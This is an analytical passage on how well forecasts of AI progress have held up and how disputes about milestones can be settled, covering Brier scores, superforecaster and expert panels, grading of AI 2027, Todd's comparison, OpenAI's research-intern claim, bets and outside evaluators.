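Genre and Parpais report that 38% of firms in France say a lack of use cases is the main obstacle to using AI more. A manager might give that answer because the tools can't do the firm's work or because nobody there has worked out how to use them. Asking the same firms again after a much better model comes out would help show which it was. If the share fell within weeks, the obstacle had been weak tools, but if it fell only at firms that had trained their staff, the obstacle had been inside the firm.

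Comparing new firms with old ones would be the most informative test, because new firms have nothing to reorganise. Economists would need to follow every firm founded in 2026, for example, including those that closed, since the survivors would look productive even if AI had made no difference. They would also need to compare profits, not just sales per worker, because a start-up can use investors' money to increase sales at a loss. If the new firms had clearly higher output per hour than older rivals after a few years, while adoption elsewhere remained slow, that would suggest the delay was due more to the older firms than to AI.

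## How forecasts have fared and how disputes are settled

It would take years to track firms founded in 2026, but many forecasts about AI have already reached their deadlines. People can score a forecast only if it has a question fixed in advance, a date, a probability and a rule for deciding the outcome. "AI will soon transform mathematics" is too vague to score, but people could score a forecast that gives a 10% chance of an AI system reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, as judged by the olympiad's own graders.

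Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the square of the difference between the probability they gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. In 2022, superforecasters (people with excellent records on questions about world events) gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching olympiad gold as early as it did, in July 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

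| Forecast | Brier score if AI wins gold | Brier score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% (superforecasters) | 0.95 | 0.0005 |
| 8.6% (experts) | 0.84 | 0.007 |
| 50% (a pure guess) | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Someone guessing would have beaten both groups on this question but would lose to them over many questions. On ForecastBench, a test of many questions, superforecasters averaged 0.081 and the AI model GPT-4.5 averaged 0.101, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. One bad score doesn't prove a forecaster is bad, since about one in 43 events with a 2.3% chance should happen.

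The Brier score also rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²), but a worse score of 0.30 by claiming to be certain it will happen.

### Superforecasters and expert panels

Groups of forecasters are usually well calibrated, meaning that events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. *The knowability of the future* finds this in about one million settled contracts on prediction markets, where people bet on events. Forecasts about AI, however, have not been well calibrated.

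The olympiad question came from a tournament with 169 superforecasters and experts. Three of the tournament's other questions were about AI benchmark scores. Across these four questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. The same people were too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general.

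The superforecasters' errors on the four AI questions are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones, because faster progress in language models would raise all four results. Multiplying their probabilities gives the combination a one-in-32,000 chance, but that treats the results as independent. Across all 38 settled questions, individual forecasters also failed to beat a formula that extended existing trends.

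The institute now surveys a regular panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

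Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel also forecast METR's longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) acknowledges that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The median expert expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours by 2030, but METR's November results already imply almost seven hours.

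People who follow AI more closely did better in a 2025 survey of 421 forecasters. They were unusually bullish about AI, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that their median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. Their forecasts were slightly too high for one programming benchmark and 20 percentage points too low for a cybersecurity one. They also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion.

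Cotra's record shows how hard it is to correct for past underestimates. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours (median), with a 60% chance of it falling between about 15 and 40 hours. METR then estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, a post on Cotra's blog Planned Obsolescence, called the January forecast much too conservative and raised it to more than 100 hours. But in November, METR found horizons of at most 27 hours for public models. So far the January forecast looks closer than its replacement, though the comparison is rough because METR had changed the tasks by then.

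### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* made enough dated predictions for its authors to compare the pace of events with the scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on quantitative measures was at about 65% of the predicted pace. A preliminary update in July raised the estimate to about 75%.

OpenAI's valuation shows roughly how such a figure is calculated. The scenario, published in April 2025, predicted that the company would be worth $500 billion in June, but it didn't reach that value until October. The rise took about six months instead of about two, so on this measure events moved at a third of the predicted pace. However, OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction, at about $20 billion a year rather than $18 billion.

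The overall percentage depends on how such results are combined. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 65% by averaging over categories of prediction, which they consider the better method. The individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. An error in the original chart also makes the result for METR's 80% time horizon ambiguous. The horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of their model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published.

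Lifland and Kokotajlo also judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on pace, though this is harder to check. *AI 2027* had predicted that programming agents would take instructions through workplace chat programs such as Slack. Lifland and Kokotajlo did not see this happening especially often. They still counted the prediction as correct in spirit because agents were working more autonomously, but a stricter grader could have marked it wrong.

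*AI 2027* has AI go from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, it would happen several months earlier, between about August 2027 and the end of 2028. In February the authors expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

### Todd's comparison

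Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares 18 months of forecasts with events up to October.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro score (programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
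| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion a year (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves a mathematics problem on the level of a Millennium Prize problem | about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. He says AI company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. When a leader predicted something within six months, assuming it would take six to 18 months would have worked pretty well. Todd made five formal forecasts of his own. The results fell within his range for three of them, and the other two forecasts were much too low. He had expected a pace roughly halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began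 in 2024, but progress stayed on the faster one.

Todd checked the December forecasts in October, which made underestimates easier to find than overestimates. A score could already have passed its forecast, but a score below its forecast still had time to reach it. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) describes a similar problem with yes-or-no questions. Suppose forecasters correctly give each of 40 events a 50% chance of happening within two years, and 20 happen, spread evenly over that time. After one year, ten have happened and the other 30 questions are still open. Anyone who counts only the settled questions will see that all ten events happened and conclude that the forecasters were far too cautious.

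This bias can't explain the FrontierMath result, where the score was almost three times Todd's forecast with three months left. But it weakens the claim that almost everyone forecast progress that was too slow, because it takes longer to find out that a forecast was too fast. Todd points out that he may have been too fast in forecasting that frontier AI companies would have $225 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026.

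The choice of forecasts matters at least as much as the timing. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website that records "the loudest public predictions about AI", gives almost the opposite impression. By September, five of its 11 forecasts had come due, and only the one about olympiad gold had come true. The misses included predictions that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and be smarter than any human by the end of that year. Five headline predictions are a poor sample, but the ledger's verdict is compatible with Todd's, because a forecast that comes true a year late is a miss in the ledger but fairly good by Todd's standard.

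### From short-term records to long-term forecasts

A forecaster's good record on next year's benchmarks is weak evidence that their forecast for 2035 is right. In the 2022 tournament, short-term accuracy barely correlated with participants' beliefs about long-term risks. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that good calibration on short-term questions doesn't guarantee accuracy about unprecedented events.

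A result favours one view over another only if it was more likely under that view. Suppose one forecaster expects full automation by 2028 and gave a benchmark result a 60% chance, while another expects automation in 2040 and gave the same result a 50% chance. If the result occurs, a reader who had found them equally credible should now favour the first by only 55% to 45%. Epoch AI gives Lifland and Erdil as an example of two people who disagree about what benchmark gains mean, so they could forecast the same scores and still expect full automation at very different times.

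Both sides can therefore say that events have proved them right. People who expected fast progress can cite olympiad gold, FrontierMath and AI companies' revenue, while people who expected slow economic change can point out that AI has had no large effect on GDP or total employment, which Todd and most other forecasters also predicted. But the first group mostly expects the largest economic effects later, and the second group's view is compatible with rapid gains in the models, so none of these results tests their main disagreement.

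Short-term records are still useful for short-term forecasts. Forecasters who have repeatedly underestimated benchmark scores have good reason to raise their next forecast, or at least to start from the recent trend. Todd's rule for company leaders is much less useful over longer periods. In September 2026, OpenAI said it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028, 18 months away. If Todd's rule held and this took one to three times as long as the company expected, the automated researcher would arrive between March 2028 and March 2031. That range is wide enough to include most of the disagreement about when AI research will be automated.

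### Milestones that leave room for dispute

OpenAI had set itself an earlier deadline, September 2026, for an automated research intern. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that an "intern-level AI research assistant" was plausible by that deadline, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). In March 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described the goal as an "autonomous" intern that could handle tasks that take a person a few days.

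On 6 September OpenAI said that "according to our measurements" it had met its goal of building an automated research intern, though it defined the intern as working "under human direction". Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objects that OpenAI judged its own work, since no outsider had chosen the target, defined an intern or measured the result.

Even if OpenAI is honest, the result is hard to interpret because the definition includes no success rate. A system could meet it by finishing one in ten multi-day tasks or nine in ten. "Under human direction" could mean a single instruction at the start or a correction every hour. OpenAI did publish data, describe its methods and call its measurements preliminary, so outsiders have more to examine than a bare announcement.

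The goal would have been better if OpenAI had named a test for it in October 2025. For example, an outside group could have chosen 50 research tasks that take skilled people two to five days, and OpenAI could have promised that its system would finish at least half with no more than one intervention each. People could then have agreed on whether the system had met the standard, even if they disagreed about whether it was the right one for an intern. OpenAI still has time to write such a test for its 2028 goal.

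Forecasters face a similar problem when the outcome depends on a company's own categories. The 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk level it assigned to AI persuasion. OpenAI removed the category that April, so the question had no answer.

Even independent tests can produce conflicting results about whether AI has reached a milestone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* puts several AI systems level with the best human forecasters. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters, but by a margin so small that luck could easily explain it. The four highest individual scores all belonged to professionals. Whether AI has caught up therefore depends on whether people compare it with a team or with the best individuals.

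Artificial general intelligence has no agreed test, so the institute's panel forecasts whether more than half its members will agree that such a system exists. A vote gives a clear answer, but it measures expert opinion, and readers can easily mistake a forecast of the vote for a forecast about the technology. *Introducing LEAP* (2025), a forum discussion of the panel, describes one such mistake. The average expert had predicted that 23% of panelists would say in 2030 that events most resembled a scenario of rapid progress. An early version of the report presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, and the institute corrected the wording after criticism. The two are different because, if every expert were sure that the panel would split 23 to 77, they would all give rapid progress almost no chance of winning the vote.

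### Bets, joint tests, evaluators and advance questions

People who make public bets have to pay if they are wrong. At the end of 2024, the AI critic Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027. One task is to convert written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can verify, so a program could check the result. Another is to write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, and the two men could easily disagree about whether an AI's books were that good.

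The odds in a bet also show how confident each side is. Someone who risks $200 to win $100 makes money on average only if the chance of winning is above two thirds. But bets work poorly for distant dates because they tie up money for years. People who expect superintelligence to transform the economy may also care little about money they would receive afterwards.

In a joint test, opponents agree in advance on what would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in 2023, calling it adversarial collaboration. People who were worried about AI risk and people who doubted it looked for questions about the near future that could bring their views closer. They found some, but the groups ended almost as far apart on the long-term risk as they began. Such work can still show where a disagreement lies. Kokotajlo and Erdil, for example, could agree on how much faster research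 would have to become, with a fixed stock of chips, to count as evidence for a software-only singularity.

An outside evaluator is most useful when the evidence is inside a company. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best example so far, because public scores alone could not have shown how the unreleased models were performing. But an evaluator's report settles a dispute only for people who trust the evaluator, and Anthropic's redactions kept readers from checking much of the reasoning. A company could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance which figures the evaluator may publish, whatever the results.

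Writing questions before the results are known is the easiest of the four methods, and anyone can do it. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* introduces a survey on benchmark scores, revenue, uplift and public opinion. Because the questions are set in advance, readers would notice if the organisers dropped the ones that went badly for them. The organisers can still write questions that favour their own view, so it would help if people who expect slow progress wrote half of them.

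These methods would work best together. For example, Lifland and Tadepalli disagree about how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI rather than from extra chips. They could write down now how they would calculate AI's share of any acceleration over the next six months. METR could collect the figures on staff and computing power, and Anthropic could agree to let METR publish the resulting percentage even if the underlying figures stayed secret.
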